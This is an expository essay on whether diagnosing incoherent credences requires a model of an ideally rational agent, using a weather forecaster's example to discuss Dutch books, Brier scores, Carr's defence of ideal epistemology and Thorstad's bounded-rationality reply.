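# Whether diagnosing incoherence in real reasoning requires a model of an ideally rational agent

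## What it means to diagnose incoherence, and what an ideal agent is

Judgments are incoherent when they cannot fit together, whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also gives 0.6 to no rain. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but hers add up to 1.2. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists have studied errors of this kind since the 1920s, often by comparing real reasoners with an ideal agent, an imagined reasoner who has unlimited time, memory and computing power and makes no mistakes. The comparison is awkward because no person or machine is like that. Some theorists hold that we need the ideal agent to say what the forecaster has done wrong. Others think that adding up her probabilities is enough, or that the standard should be adapted to the abilities of the reasoner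 being judged.

### Credences and the sure loss

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. One way to give the number a meaning is to tie it to prices. If the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.6, she regards 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Suppose her credence that it will stay dry is also 0.6, so she regards 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays 1.20 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together certain to lose her money. If both credences were 0.4 instead, the bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 0.80, and she would owe 1 whether or not it rained.

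The rules she has broken are the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them in this form:

1. For every proposition A, 0 ≤ pr(A) ≤ 1.
2. If A is a tautology (a sentence true by its logical form alone, such as "it will rain or it will not"), then pr(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then pr(A or B) = pr(A) + pr(B).

Rain and no rain cannot both happen, so by axiom 3 the forecaster's credence in "rain or no rain" must be 1.2, but by axiom 2 it must be 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys these axioms. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti defined coherent credences as those that allow no Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Two theorems connect these definitions. If a person's betting prices break an axiom, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse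 in 1955, showing that prices that obey the axioms never guarantee a loss, at least if the bets are finite in number. The Dutch book argument for coherence needs both theorems, because a sure loss that threatened coherent and incoherent bettors alike would be no reason to prefer coherence.

The forecaster may never have considered the sentence "it will rain or it will not". That does not matter on a weaker reading of the axioms, which de Finetti favoured. On this reading, a set of credences is coherent if one could add the missing credences, without changing the existing ones, and get a full assignment that obeys the axioms. Her credences are still incoherent, because no full assignment that obeys the axioms can give 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain.

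Losing money is a practical harm, and many philosophers have wanted a reason for coherence that has to do with truth. The Brier score helps to supply one. It measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its proposition (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. The forecaster, whose credences in rain and no rain are both 0.6, scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 either way, so she could have known in advance that a coherent pair would beat hers. James Joyce's 1998 argument for the axioms rests on the general result that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever happens.

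| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Result of buying both tickets | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | loses 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | breaks even | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | breaks even | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The bottom row shows that coherent credences can still be inaccurate. A forecaster with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain is perfectly coherent, but on a dry day she is far less accurate than her incoherent colleague. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) follows the psychologist Kenneth Hammond in distinguishing coherence, the agreement of judgments with each other, from correspondence, their agreement with the world. We can test coherence by examining the judgments alone, but to test correspondence we also need to know the right answer.

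### What the ideal agent has

Hájek and Lin (2017) call an ideally rational agent the "poster child" of Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies norms for credences. Theorists differ on which features this agent has, but Carr's list in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* is representative.

The agent's credences obey the axioms, and each is a single, exact real number. The agent is logically omniscient, meaning it is certain of every logical truth, however long the proof. This follows from the axioms as philosophers usually state them, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1. The agent also has a credence in every compound of the propositions it has credences in, so if it has one in A and one in B, it has one in "A and B". Its all-or-nothing beliefs, if it has any, are consistent and include whatever follows from them.

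The ideal agent also updates by conditionalization as soon as evidence comes in. It drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up its credences in the rest proportionally until they sum to 1. Suppose its credence is 0.3 that the barometer will fall and rain will follow, and 0.1 that the barometer will fall and the day will stay dry. When it learns that the barometer has fallen, it immediately raises its credence in rain to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

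How far this lies from anything real comes out in a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells. Someone with 140 logically independent beliefs who wanted to check them all for consistency would face about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to get through them. (The entry describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways in which 140 sentences can be true or false.)

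The ideal agent does not know everything and can be wrong about tomorrow's weather. Carr points out that a duty to believe all truths would undermine itself. If it will rain and the forecaster is unsure that it will, she would have to believe both truths, but believing the first would make the second false. The axioms also do not settle what the agent's credence in rain should be before any evidence arrives. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting point, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, typically that the agent spread its credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. There may therefore be many answers to what the ideal agent would think, but none of them assigns 0.6 to both rain and no rain.

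Economists use a related ideal agent, *homo economicus*, who has complete information about the available options and perfect foresight of their consequences. This agent mainly models choice and preference, and coherence of preferences is a separate matter from coherence of credences.

Carr distinguishes two senses of "ideal". A descriptive idealisation is a simplification. Physicists imagine a block sliding on a frictionless plane because friction obscures how force, mass and acceleration are related, and philosophers imagine a reasoner without computational limits for a similar reason. A normative idealisation shows what reasoning would be like if nothing were wrong with it. Carr takes the ideal agent to be both, with two reservations. She thinks the norms for the ideal agent are genuine norms that apply to actual people, not just approximations to some messier truth. She also thinks that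 coming closer to the ideal need not always be an improvement.

If the ideal agent is a simplified description of how people think, then evidence that people think otherwise counts against it, and the description should be made more realistic. If it is a picture of perfection, the same evidence shows only that people are imperfect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists treat the frictionless plane as a first step and expect a more realistic model to replace it, at least for accuracy, whereas many philosophers take their results about ideal agents as final. The success of idealisation in physics is therefore weak support for normative idealisation. A defender of perfection as a standard needs some other argument for it, and Carr offers one.

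### Needed for what?

Someone who claims that a diagnosis needs the ideal agent might mean that, without the ideal agent, nobody could *detect* the incoherence, that nobody could *justify* calling it a fault, or that nobody could *correct* it. These are separate claims, and the forecaster's case suggests that some of them could be true and others false.

A clerk who knows that the two numbers about rain should sum to 1 can catch the error without imagining a being who knows all of logic. An ideal agent would obey the rule he applies, but a standard is different from a model of an agent who meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* draws a useful comparison with arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the normative standard for adding whole numbers, for children and adults alike, though they do not describe how people add or how to teach addition. A teacher who marks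 7 + 5 = 13 as wrong depends on that standard but not on a theory of a perfect calculator. Baron similarly says that most normative models in his field, the psychology of judgment and decision making, are standards for evaluating answers and do not specify a procedure for reaching them. Two numbers about rain are an especially easy case, though, and checking many judgments, or one judgment about a hard theorem, may take a great deal of computation.

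Justification is harder. The Dutch book seems to show what is wrong with the forecaster, but she loses money only if someone offers her the bets and she takes them. A careless bookmaker might even buy both tickets from her at 0.60 each, guaranteeing her a gain of 0.20. Alan Hájek gives the name "Czech Book" to the corresponding argument that one ought to violate the axioms so as to be open to sure gains. He also blocks it by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair, which removes the symmetry between the two arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books adds a more troubling case, of a person who has no idea whether some sentence is a logical truth. If it is one, any credence below 1 exposes her to a sure loss, yet a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty without grounds.

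For such reasons, some philosophers treat the sure loss as a symptom and look for the fault in the credences themselves. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, starts from a person who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q". That person falls short of ideal rationality, and Christensen suggests that someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" falls short in much the same way. This argument openly appeals to an ideal. Whether it has to is an open question, because "falls short" can mean something weaker than "is to blame". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes what ought to be from what someone ought to do. It ought to be that there are no wars, but there may be times when a government ought to fight one. Likewise, it ought to be that the forecaster's credences fit together, but if she has not noticed the misfit, it may be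 false that she ought to remove it immediately.

The axioms give little help with correcting incoherent credences. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in a claim and its negation would be coherent, but so would 0.4 and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.99 and 0.01. To choose among them, a forecaster has to go back to how she arrived at her original numbers, which might involve satellite pictures or a slip of the pen. Baron warns that a normative model can defeat itself when people adopt it as a procedure, because the time they spend calculating may outweigh the benefit of a better answer. A cruder rule of thumb may then leave them better off by the model's own measure.

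### The steps of a diagnosis

Someone diagnosing incoherence first chooses a standard, here the axioms of probability. He then tests the judgments against it, finds that 0.6 and 0.6 fail, and measures the violation. The sum is 0.2 too high, the sure loss is 0.20 for tickets worth 1, and the Brier score is 0.02 worse than that of 0.5 and 0.5. He therefore also has to decide which of these figures, if any, counts as a degree of incoherence.

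The next step is attribution, which means deciding whether the reasoner is at fault. The forecaster may have slipped once, or she may consistently overrate whatever she is asked about. Baron reserves the word "bias" for systematic deviations. She may also have understood the questions differently from the questioner, taking "rain" to mean rain anywhere in the county and "no rain" to mean a dry city centre, in which case her answers were never incoherent. Crupi and Girotto, whose contribution Elqayam and Over (2016) summarise in *From Is to Ought*, think that many apparent disputes about the right standard of reasoning are really about how to match the question or the answer to a norm. Correction is nominally the last step, but in practice the steps inform one another and nobody takes them strictly in order, as Baron concedes of his own discipline's version of the plan.

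On the ideal position, the axioms apply to everyone, including reasoners who cannot satisfy them, and any departure from them is irrational. Limited time and memory may excuse the forecaster for violating the axioms, but the axioms remain the standard of rationality.

The bounded position goes back to Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s to replace perfect rationality with a kind that suits the information and computing capacity organisms have. On this view, a reasoner who makes good use of what she has is not at fault for an incoherence if removing it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

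Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans set out the descriptive position in 2011. It holds that psychologists of reasoning should stop evaluating people against normative standards and instead measure rationality by whether people achieve their own goals. An incoherent pair of credences is then something to explain. Evans is willing to call such incoherence an error, but he takes it as evidence of limited capacity, not irrationality.

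## The case for a standard that nobody can meet

The obvious objection to judging people by the ideal standard is that no forecaster has ever met it or ever will. The philosopher Jennifer Carr wrote *Why Ideal Epistemology?* largely to answer this objection. McKenna and Dunne note in their survey of the debate, *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, that other philosophers have cited her paper widely.

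Carr breaks the objection into three challenges. The first is that defenders of the ideal have changed the subject. We ordinarily call many people rational, but nobody meets the ideal standard, so either ordinary usage is badly mistaken or "rational" has taken on a new meaning. The second relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can be logically omniscient, it seems false that anybody ought to be. The third is that the ideal is pointless, because if everyone is always irrational, the standard cannot distinguish a careful judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist.

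### What "ought" depends on

Carr's answers start from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of the word "ought". On this theory, the meaning of "ought" depends on which circumstances we hold fixed and how we rank possible situations from better to worse, both of which vary with context. The fixed circumstances determine which situations are still possible. "You ought to do X" is true if you do X in all the best of those situations.

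Carr illustrates this with a borrower called Kerry, whose library books are due at 6 p.m. Kerry ought to return them by six. But it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, so given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, though they seem to conflict. The library's rules rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, with returning the books on time at the top and returning them late with a fine somewhere below. When we say that Kerry ought to return them tomorrow, we assume that she will be late, which rules out the best situations, and we judge what she ought to do by the best of those that remain.

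Carr thinks that we evaluate reasoning in the same way. Suppose our forecaster has taken barometer readings all week and has forgotten Tuesday's. Ideally, her credences ought to reflect every reading she took, but given that she has forgotten one, they ought to fit the readings she remembers. On Carr's proposal, the ideal and bounded standards use a single ranking of states of mind, though only the bounded standard holds some of her cognitive limits fixed. Similarly, a librarian who complains that Kerry should have been on time and one who tells her to pay the fine are talking about the same rules. This is how Carr answers the charge of changing the subject.

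"Can" is as flexible as "ought". Carr says that she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, in the sense that her skeleton permits it and a few years of stretching would get her there. In another sense she cannot, because she would fall if she tried today. She applies this to belief using somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of one's own limbs belongs to someone else. When people with this delusion see proof that the limb is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about whose it is. In one sense they cannot believe otherwise, yet their belief is clearly irrational. Carr concludes that even everyday evaluation obeys only a weak version of "ought implies can". For the ideal standard, the principle may require little more than that the standard is not absolutely impossible to meet.

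The delusion example only partly supports the ideal standard. Someone who believes that her arm is not her own still has every idea needed to think "this is my arm", and almost anyone else would think it. But no human being could check 140 beliefs for consistency by going through all the cases. A critic can therefore accept that people sometimes ought to believe what they cannot bring themselves to believe, and still deny that anyone ought to do what no human can do. Kerry's case does not answer this critic, because she could have set out earlier, whereas the forecaster could never have become logically omniscient. It may be safest to read the ideal standard as a claim about how credences ought to be, in the sense in which there ought to be no wars.

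To the charge of pointlessness, Carr replies that rules still apply to people who have already broken one of them. She imagines library rules along these lines:

1. Return books by their due dates.
2. If you have overdue books, pay your fines.
3. If you have unpaid fines, answer calls from the collections agency.

A borrower who can no longer be a perfect library patron still has obligations. Carr ranks the norms of reasoning in a similar list, which she admits is oversimplified. At the top of the list, a reasoner starts from permissible credences and conditionalizes on everything she learns. If her starting credences were impermissible, she should depart from conditionalization and adopt the credences she would have reached from permissible ones. If she has forgotten some of her evidence, she should conditionalize on what she remembers.

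### Sen's two mountains

If nobody follows the top rule, we might ignore it and study the lower ones. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in 2006 against political philosophers who start by describing a perfectly just society. In Carr's retelling, a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains in front of her without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world.

Carr replies that the top of the ranking has a status that the rest lacks, which she calls being "normatively robust". A robust evaluation meets two conditions. First, it does not rest on convention, which she defines as a regularity that helps people coordinate when another would have served equally well, such as driving on the right. Second, it is not "seriously context-sensitive", meaning that there is one privileged way to choose the ranking and the fixed circumstances. The moral "ought" would meet this second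 condition if there were a single true moral theory, because that theory would determine which ranking to use. Carr argues that evaluations by an ideal standard can meet both conditions and that evaluations by a bounded standard never do.

If she is right, Sen's analogy fails, because the heights of mountains do not depend on what hikers have agreed. But her reply does not show that the hiker needs to know about the tallest mountain. Sen could accept Carr's own view that the ideal rules fix only the top of the ranking, and that we cannot work out the rest from them, for instance by measuring how far each state of mind is from the ideal.

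Some comparisons between agents who fall short of the ideal also don't depend on convention. Suppose the forecaster has a colleague whose credences in rain and no rain are both 0.55. They add up to 1.1, so she is incoherent too. But whether or not it rains, her Brier score is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 and the forecaster's is 0.52, so she is more accurate. We can see this without knowing which credences would be ideal. Carr's claim is more plausible if we take it to be about the rules of reasoning that a community accepts, and her detailed arguments are mostly about those.

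### Fictional Lagrange and the sources of convention

Carr assumes, following the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci and others, that calling people rational or irrational serves a purpose. We want true beliefs and get many of them from other people, so we encourage others to reason in ways that make them worth trusting. She then finds five places where convention or context affects what we count as rational.

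One example is the choice between methods of generalising from experience. Suppose I need to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before I am 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while you need only 19. Each of us can expect our own rule to be more accurate, judged from our own position, and there may be no neutral way to decide between them. We will trust each other's reports more if we share a rule, so there is pressure to agree on one, but which one we choose is arbitrary.

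Unlimited computing power would not break this tie, because even an ideal agent needs a starting point. If such ties exist, they threaten any ideal standard that picks out a single rule for learning from experience. In her footnotes, Carr allows that objective Bayesianism might turn out to be partly conventional, but she says she is not convinced that the ties are real. The ties would not threaten the requirement of coherence, because both quokka rules can be coherent.

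Her best example concerns deduction. Lagrange's four-square theorem states that every natural number is the sum of the squares of four whole numbers. For example, 23 = 9 + 9 + 4 + 1. A character called Fictional Lagrange infers the theorem from Peano's axioms in a single step. His inference is valid, so it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But most philosophers who reflect on the case feel that it is not rational for him to believe the theorem on this basis, and that he has made something like a lucky guess. Dogramaci gives a simpler case of the same kind, using two logical truths. A beginner in logic may write down "if p and q, then p" without proof, but seems unjustified if she does the same with Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then".

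Carr attributes the difference to our limits. There are infinitely many valid rules of inference, so nobody can adopt them all, and each of us needs a small set from which we can derive a great deal. Many different sets would do equally well. But people need roughly the same set to check and trust each other's reasoning, so the community settles on one and treats inferences outside it as irrational. Oddly, this bounded standard is stricter than the ideal in this case. Everyday evaluation forbids Fictional Lagrange's inference even though the ideal standard permits it. In fact, an ideal agent with any opinion about the theorem would have to be certain of it.

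Groups are also more limited than their members. Carr suggests that Pig Latin caught on as a children's code, and letter-by-letter ciphers did not, because a large and arbitrary set of rules is hard to establish as a convention even if each person could learn it. A community will therefore leave out some good rules of reasoning that individuals could handle. Carr does not assume that anyone chose the rules deliberately. Natural selection may have determined some of them, by making certain inferences obvious to us and others baffling, and local custom may have determined the rest.

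The remaining two sources concern the circumstances that we hold fixed. When we judge reasoning, we make allowances for slow thinking and limited memory, but not usually for prejudice, wishful thinking or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Carr rejects two explanations for this difference. The first is that we excuse only the limits that all humans share. But many biases are just as widespread, and if Fictional Lagrange turned out to exist, the rest of us would not become irrational for lacking his gift. The second is that we excuse only the limits that we cannot reduce, but people can improve their memory with mnemonics and their logic with practice. She thinks that any sharp line between the limits we excuse and those we don't could have been drawn elsewhere. We move the line in ordinary conversation, for example when we call a man's plan rational given his exaggerated view of his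 driving.

We also make few allowances for differences between individuals when we judge their beliefs, although we do in ethics. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give $123 billion to charity, but nobody thinks that you do. Carr argues that if there were a privileged sense of "can" for beliefs, it would vary with the person in a similar way. Yet we do not excuse a committed conspiracy theorist for being especially disposed to believe in conspiracies. Carr suspects that we ignore such differences for convenience, since a community could hardly coordinate on standards if it had to study everyone's psychology before applying them.

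Carr says that any one of the five would be enough to show that bounded standards are not robust. An ideal standard avoids at least the problem with deduction, because an unlimited reasoner could adopt every valid rule and would not have to choose among them. Dogramaci concluded from cases like Fictional Lagrange that there can be no general theory of rational belief, but Carr thinks Dogramaci has shown this only for limited reasoners.

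Carr answers the objection that if only the ideal is robust, we should stop caring about robustness. She argues that our conventions exist to help us reach the truth, and that other conventions would do this better if we had fewer limits. For example, if we could choose what to forget, a rule against losing information would be useful. She asks us to imagine removing the limits one by one until no alternative would serve us equally well. The standard that remains is the ideal one, and it is no longer a convention. The argument works well for deduction but less well for the quokkas, where removing the limits may leave several equally good rules.

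### Thorstad's defence of bounded standards

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, David Thorstad defends a bounded standard that applies to ways of thinking as well as to the beliefs they produce. Carr claims that bounded standards are conventional or seriously context-sensitive, and Thorstad aims to show that they need not be. He does not try to show that we can do without the ideal.

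In his view, the conventions in Carr's argument come from Dogramaci's theory of what evaluation is for and have no special connection with cognitive limits. One could instead hold that people with limited abilities should think in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate or most coherent, or has the best consequences. None of these standards depends on what a community has agreed. He adds that most theorists of bounded rationality take account of individual differences. Just as having more money can make it reasonable to buy champagne instead of water, being able to think for longer can make it reasonable to do so. On this view, Carr's point about Bezos counts against everyday evaluation, which ignores individual differences, but not against theories of bounded rationality.

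Without the appeal to convention, our assessment of Fictional Lagrange may depend on which rule he is following. Thorstad argues that we should judge a strategy by how it performs on many similar problems, not by a single success. If Fictional Lagrange's rule is "from Peano's axioms, infer the four-square theorem", it never fails. But he may be following a broader rule, such as "believe any claim about numbers that strikes you as obvious". That rule could just as easily lead someone to conclude that every number is the sum of three squares, which is false for 7. We may distrust his inference because we suspect that he is using the broader rule, and our objection would then be about accuracy. But the story does not specify his rule. If we stipulate that it is the narrow one, there is no obvious reason for a bounded standard based on accuracy to forbid the inference, and that standard then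 agrees with the ideal one, contrary to our intuitions.

Thorstad uses a distinction from cognitive science to decide which limits to hold fixed. A person's cognitive architecture consists of the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. It includes the capacity of her working memory but not the beliefs currently in it. Thorstad proposes that we hold this architecture fixed and nothing else about her internal cognitive structure. He compares this to lifting a weight, where we take as given that the lifter has two arms of a certain strength and ask what she should do with them.

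The proposal sorts most of Carr's cases as she says we ordinarily do. Processing speed, storage and computing power are architectural, so we make allowances for them. Unreliable shortcuts and delusional reasoning are processes that run on the architecture, and we do not excuse them because the same mind could have run better ones. Overconfidence about driving is a product of such processes. Memory falls on both sides, because a limit on how much you can retain is architectural but forgetting your partner's birthday is not. Thorstad leaves implicit bias open, partly because researchers disagree about what it is. He also does not claim that the boundary is perfectly sharp. He points out that most philosophers distinguish culpable from innocent ignorance without being able to say exactly where the boundary lies.

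This is a serious answer to Carr, but it doesn't fit her own example of somatoparaphrenia well. If a brain lesion causes the delusion, the person may be unable to run the better process, and the lesion may be as constant as any other feature of her mind. Counting it as part of her architecture would excuse a belief that almost everyone regards as irrational. Thorstad also says that we hold the architecture fixed because we cannot change it at the moment of choice. But a forecaster who has never learned the rules of probability cannot learn them at that moment either, and her ignorance is not architectural. Thorstad presents the proposal as a starting point, and it is enough to show that Carr gave up the search for a principled line too early.

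Carr and Thorstad also differ over how ideal and bounded evaluations are related. Carr thinks they are compatible, just as it is true both that Kerry ought to come by six and that she ought to come tomorrow. Thorstad leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes account of our limits, though his replies do not depend on this view. If he is right, someone who calls the forecaster irrational for not being logically omniscient is wrong.

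### The best state a human could reach

Philosophers who recommend studying ideals differ on whether the ideal reasoner has human limits. Ralph Wedgwood, whom Thorstad quotes, suggests that we picture "an angel perched inside the thinker's head" who performs any calculation the thinker needs. In *Epistemology Idealized*, Pasnau (2013) instead takes the ideal to be the best position a human being could reach, given our powers and the world we live in.

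Pasnau argues that philosophers studied such a standard for most of the subject's history. Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* sets such high requirements for knowledge that his own works contain no clear example of it. Pasnau takes this as a sign that Aristotle was describing a goal. Descartes likewise reserved the word *scientia* for convictions based on reasons so strong that no stronger reason could ever shake them. He did not think ordinary people should give up beliefs that fell short of this. When critics objected that something he found certain might look false to God or an angel, he answered that this was of no concern to us.

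The method is to describe the human ideal first and then ask how much of it we can reasonably expect from ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. Pasnau applies it to the question of whether people may trust their senses without being able to show that the senses are reliable. If no human could show this without arguing in a circle, then trusting the senses without proof had better be good enough, but if someone could, we might be right to ask for more. He thinks any account of what we should believe in imperfect conditions presupposes some picture of the ideal, much as many theories of the just state start from a perfectly just one.

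Thorstad denies that we need the picture. He distinguishes an ideal in Pasnau's sense, which describes a perfect state, from a normative standard, which applies directly to particular beliefs or ways of thinking. "Use the most reliable method available to you" is a normative standard. To apply it to our forecaster, we find out which methods she has and how well they work. To apply Pasnau's approach, we first describe the best-placed human forecaster, perhaps with perfect instruments and all day to think, and then decide how much of this to expect of her when she is tired at six in the morning. The description helps little with that decision. It also raises Carr's problem about which limits to hold fixed, since "the powers we have" could mean those of an average adult, a trained statistician or a statistician with a computer.

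Even defenders of the ideal, then, can mean different things by "ideal". According to McKenna and Dunne's summary of her contribution, Mona Simion argues that philosophers should do ideal epistemology and leave the study of how people actually form beliefs to psychologists and sociologists. But she accepts that findings about human abilities constrain what people ought to believe, because "ought" implies "can". Carr's ideal standard has no such constraint. In the same collection, Brett Karlan argues for starting with real reasoners instead because, he says, no useful answer to the question "how should I reason?" can ignore our limited cognitive resources.

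### Laws and commitments

A standard can apply even if no agent can follow it perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* gives the triangle inequality as an example. In a maze laid out on nearly flat ground, the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, even if nobody has a practical method for finding the shortest way through. Yudkowsky contrasts people who treat methods of reasoning as tools to use when they suit the job with people who also look for laws that hold whether or not they are useful as instructions. The *Law-Thinking* page on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, adds that someone can use Bayes' theorem as a tool without treating it as a standard for judging other methods.

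If a guide tells you that the shortest route from A to B is 3 kilometres, from B to C is 4, and from A to C is 9, you know he has made a mistake, because the route from A to C through B is only 7. You don't need a perfect guide to see this, just as the clerk who added up the forecaster's two numbers didn't need an ideal agent.

The philosopher Isaac Levi reconciled a demanding standard with people's limited abilities in another way, by distinguishing a person's commitments from her performance. If the forecaster accepts the premises of a long proof, she is committed to its conclusion, whether or not she ever follows the steps. If she fails to believe the conclusion, her performance falls short of her commitment, much as a borrower can owe money she cannot repay. Olsson, in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, identifies this distinction as one of four cornerstones of Levi's theory of knowledge. But Levi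 (1994), in *Rationality and commitment*, argued that principles of rationality should place only weak constraints on the coherence of beliefs, values and choices, and that we should not expect to derive substantial moral or theoretical conclusions from them.

Levi's approach explains better than the example of somatoparaphrenia how a standard could apply to people who can never meet it. The forecaster's commitments come from her own beliefs, so we can identify them without bringing in another reasoner. A complete list of them would include every logical consequence of those beliefs. An ideal agent who started with the same beliefs would believe everything on the list, so imagining that agent is just a way of picturing the list.

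### Testing the ideal outside ideal conditions

Daoust (2026), in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, disputes Carr's claim that only ideal epistemology can give us robust norms. He argues that idealised theory is not enough, because we also need to confirm that its main results hold in other settings. He also thinks that understanding the fundamental nature of these norms requires a framework like the one non-ideal epistemology provides, which reverses Carr's ranking of the two.

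The word "robust" may have two meanings here. Carr uses it for norms that do not depend on convention or depend seriously on context. In science, a result is robust if it survives changes in the assumptions behind it, and Kirshner and Spinner-Halev, in *Why Political Philosophy Should Be Robust*, recommend that sense to political philosophers. Daoust's call for confirmation in other settings is closer to the scientific sense. A norm could be robust in Carr's sense but not in the scientific one. For instance, Joyce's theorem guarantees, without relying on convention, that some coherent credences are more accurate than the forecaster's. It does not follow that she gains accuracy by fixing only some of her incoherent credences. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, argues that coming closer to an ideal can make things worse.

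In *The comparison problem for approximating epistemic ideals* (2023), Daoust points out that comparing a real person with an ideal agent is fair only if both have the same evidence. A forecaster's evidence about tomorrow's weather includes her record of arithmetical slips, which gives her a reason to be less confident in her calculations. An agent who never makes a mistake has no such record. If we give the agent one anyway, its evidence is misleading, and if we don't, it is answering a different question from the forecaster's.

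None of this refutes Carr's main point, that the authority of the ideal standard does not come from convention. Her case is good where coherence is concerned. But her argument is about what justifies calling a departure from the standard a fault. Someone could accept all of it without thinking that we need an ideal agent to find the departure. Before Joseph-Louis Lagrange published a proof of the four-square theorem in 1770, a mathematician who gave the theorem a credence of 0.9 was already violating the probability axioms as philosophers usually state them. Imagining an ideal agent would not have helped her discover this. She could have worked out that such an agent would be certain of the theorem if it was true and certain of its negation if it was false, but she needed a proof to find out which.

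## Standards that allow for limited time and memory

A mathematician working before 1770 could spend her time on the four-square theorem well or badly, whatever credence she gave it. She could test it on small numbers, look for a proof, or put it aside for an easier problem. A bounded standard can evaluate choices like these. To apply one, we specify the reasoner's goal, the kinds of problem she is likely to meet and the limits she works under. We then ask which available procedure does best on such problems.

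### From Simon to resource-rational analysis

Herbert Simon thought economists had gone wrong by studying what people choose and ignoring how they choose it. One of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is chess. To find the best move by exact calculation, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people still play. Simon wanted to know how people manage such problems, and he proposed that they often "satisfice", meaning that they set a threshold for what is good enough and take the first option that reaches it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that qualifies.

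In 1976 Simon called behaviour "procedurally rational" if it results from appropriate deliberation. A traveller booking a room may miss a better one, but on Simon's view her booking is rational if she searched in a sensible way.

Simon also compared rationality to a pair of scissors, with the reasoner's mental limits as one blade and the structure of her environment as the other. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed the part about the environment under the name of ecological rationality. A heuristic (a shortcut that uses only some of the available information) may work well in one environment and badly in another, so it makes little sense to call it rational or irrational without specifying the environment.

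Gigerenzer also claims that a shortcut can be more accurate than a full calculation, even when time and memory are unlimited. Suppose a forecaster has records of only 20 days and fits an elaborate formula to ten weather readings. Her formula will partly reflect accidents of those 20 days, and another 20 days would have given her a different one. Statisticians call this kind of error variance. If she instead counts the readings for and against rain, her rule will be too crude to fit the weather exactly, which is a form of bias, but it will be much less sensitive to accidents. With little data, the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found in 1999 that, with small samples, this sort of counting predicted new cases more accurately than linear regression.

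This is good evidence against the assumption that more calculation is always better, but weaker evidence against the ideal agent. An ideal agent would not have to use linear regression, and with suitable starting credences it would allow for the small sample. Bayesian statisticians do something similar when they deliberately bias their estimates with prior probabilities.

Cognitive scientists arrived at bounded standards by another route, starting with a method called rational analysis. They specify the goals of a mental process, model the environment and make minimal assumptions about computational limits. They then derive the best behaviour, compare it with what people do, and revise the model. Critics asked why the assumptions about limits should be minimal when they could be accurate, so later versions model the limits in detail. One of these, the resource-rational analysis of Falk Lieder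 and Thomas Griffiths, looks for the best use of a reasoner's limited computing resources, weighing the value of the answer against the time and effort of thinking. Simon's traveller stops at a room that is good enough, whereas a resource-rational traveller would look for the best way to search, which might be satisficing.

### Thorstad's five theses

Thorstad draws on all of these traditions and summarises his own approach in five claims:

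1. Limited abilities, and the costs of using them, affect how we ought to think, just as they affect what we ought to do. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder.
2. We should evaluate the processes by which people form beliefs at least as much as the beliefs themselves.
3. It is often rational for people to use heuristics.
4. Whether a heuristic is rational depends on the environment.
5. Many apparent failures of rationality, including incoherent credences, come from thinking that is rational given the thinker's limits.

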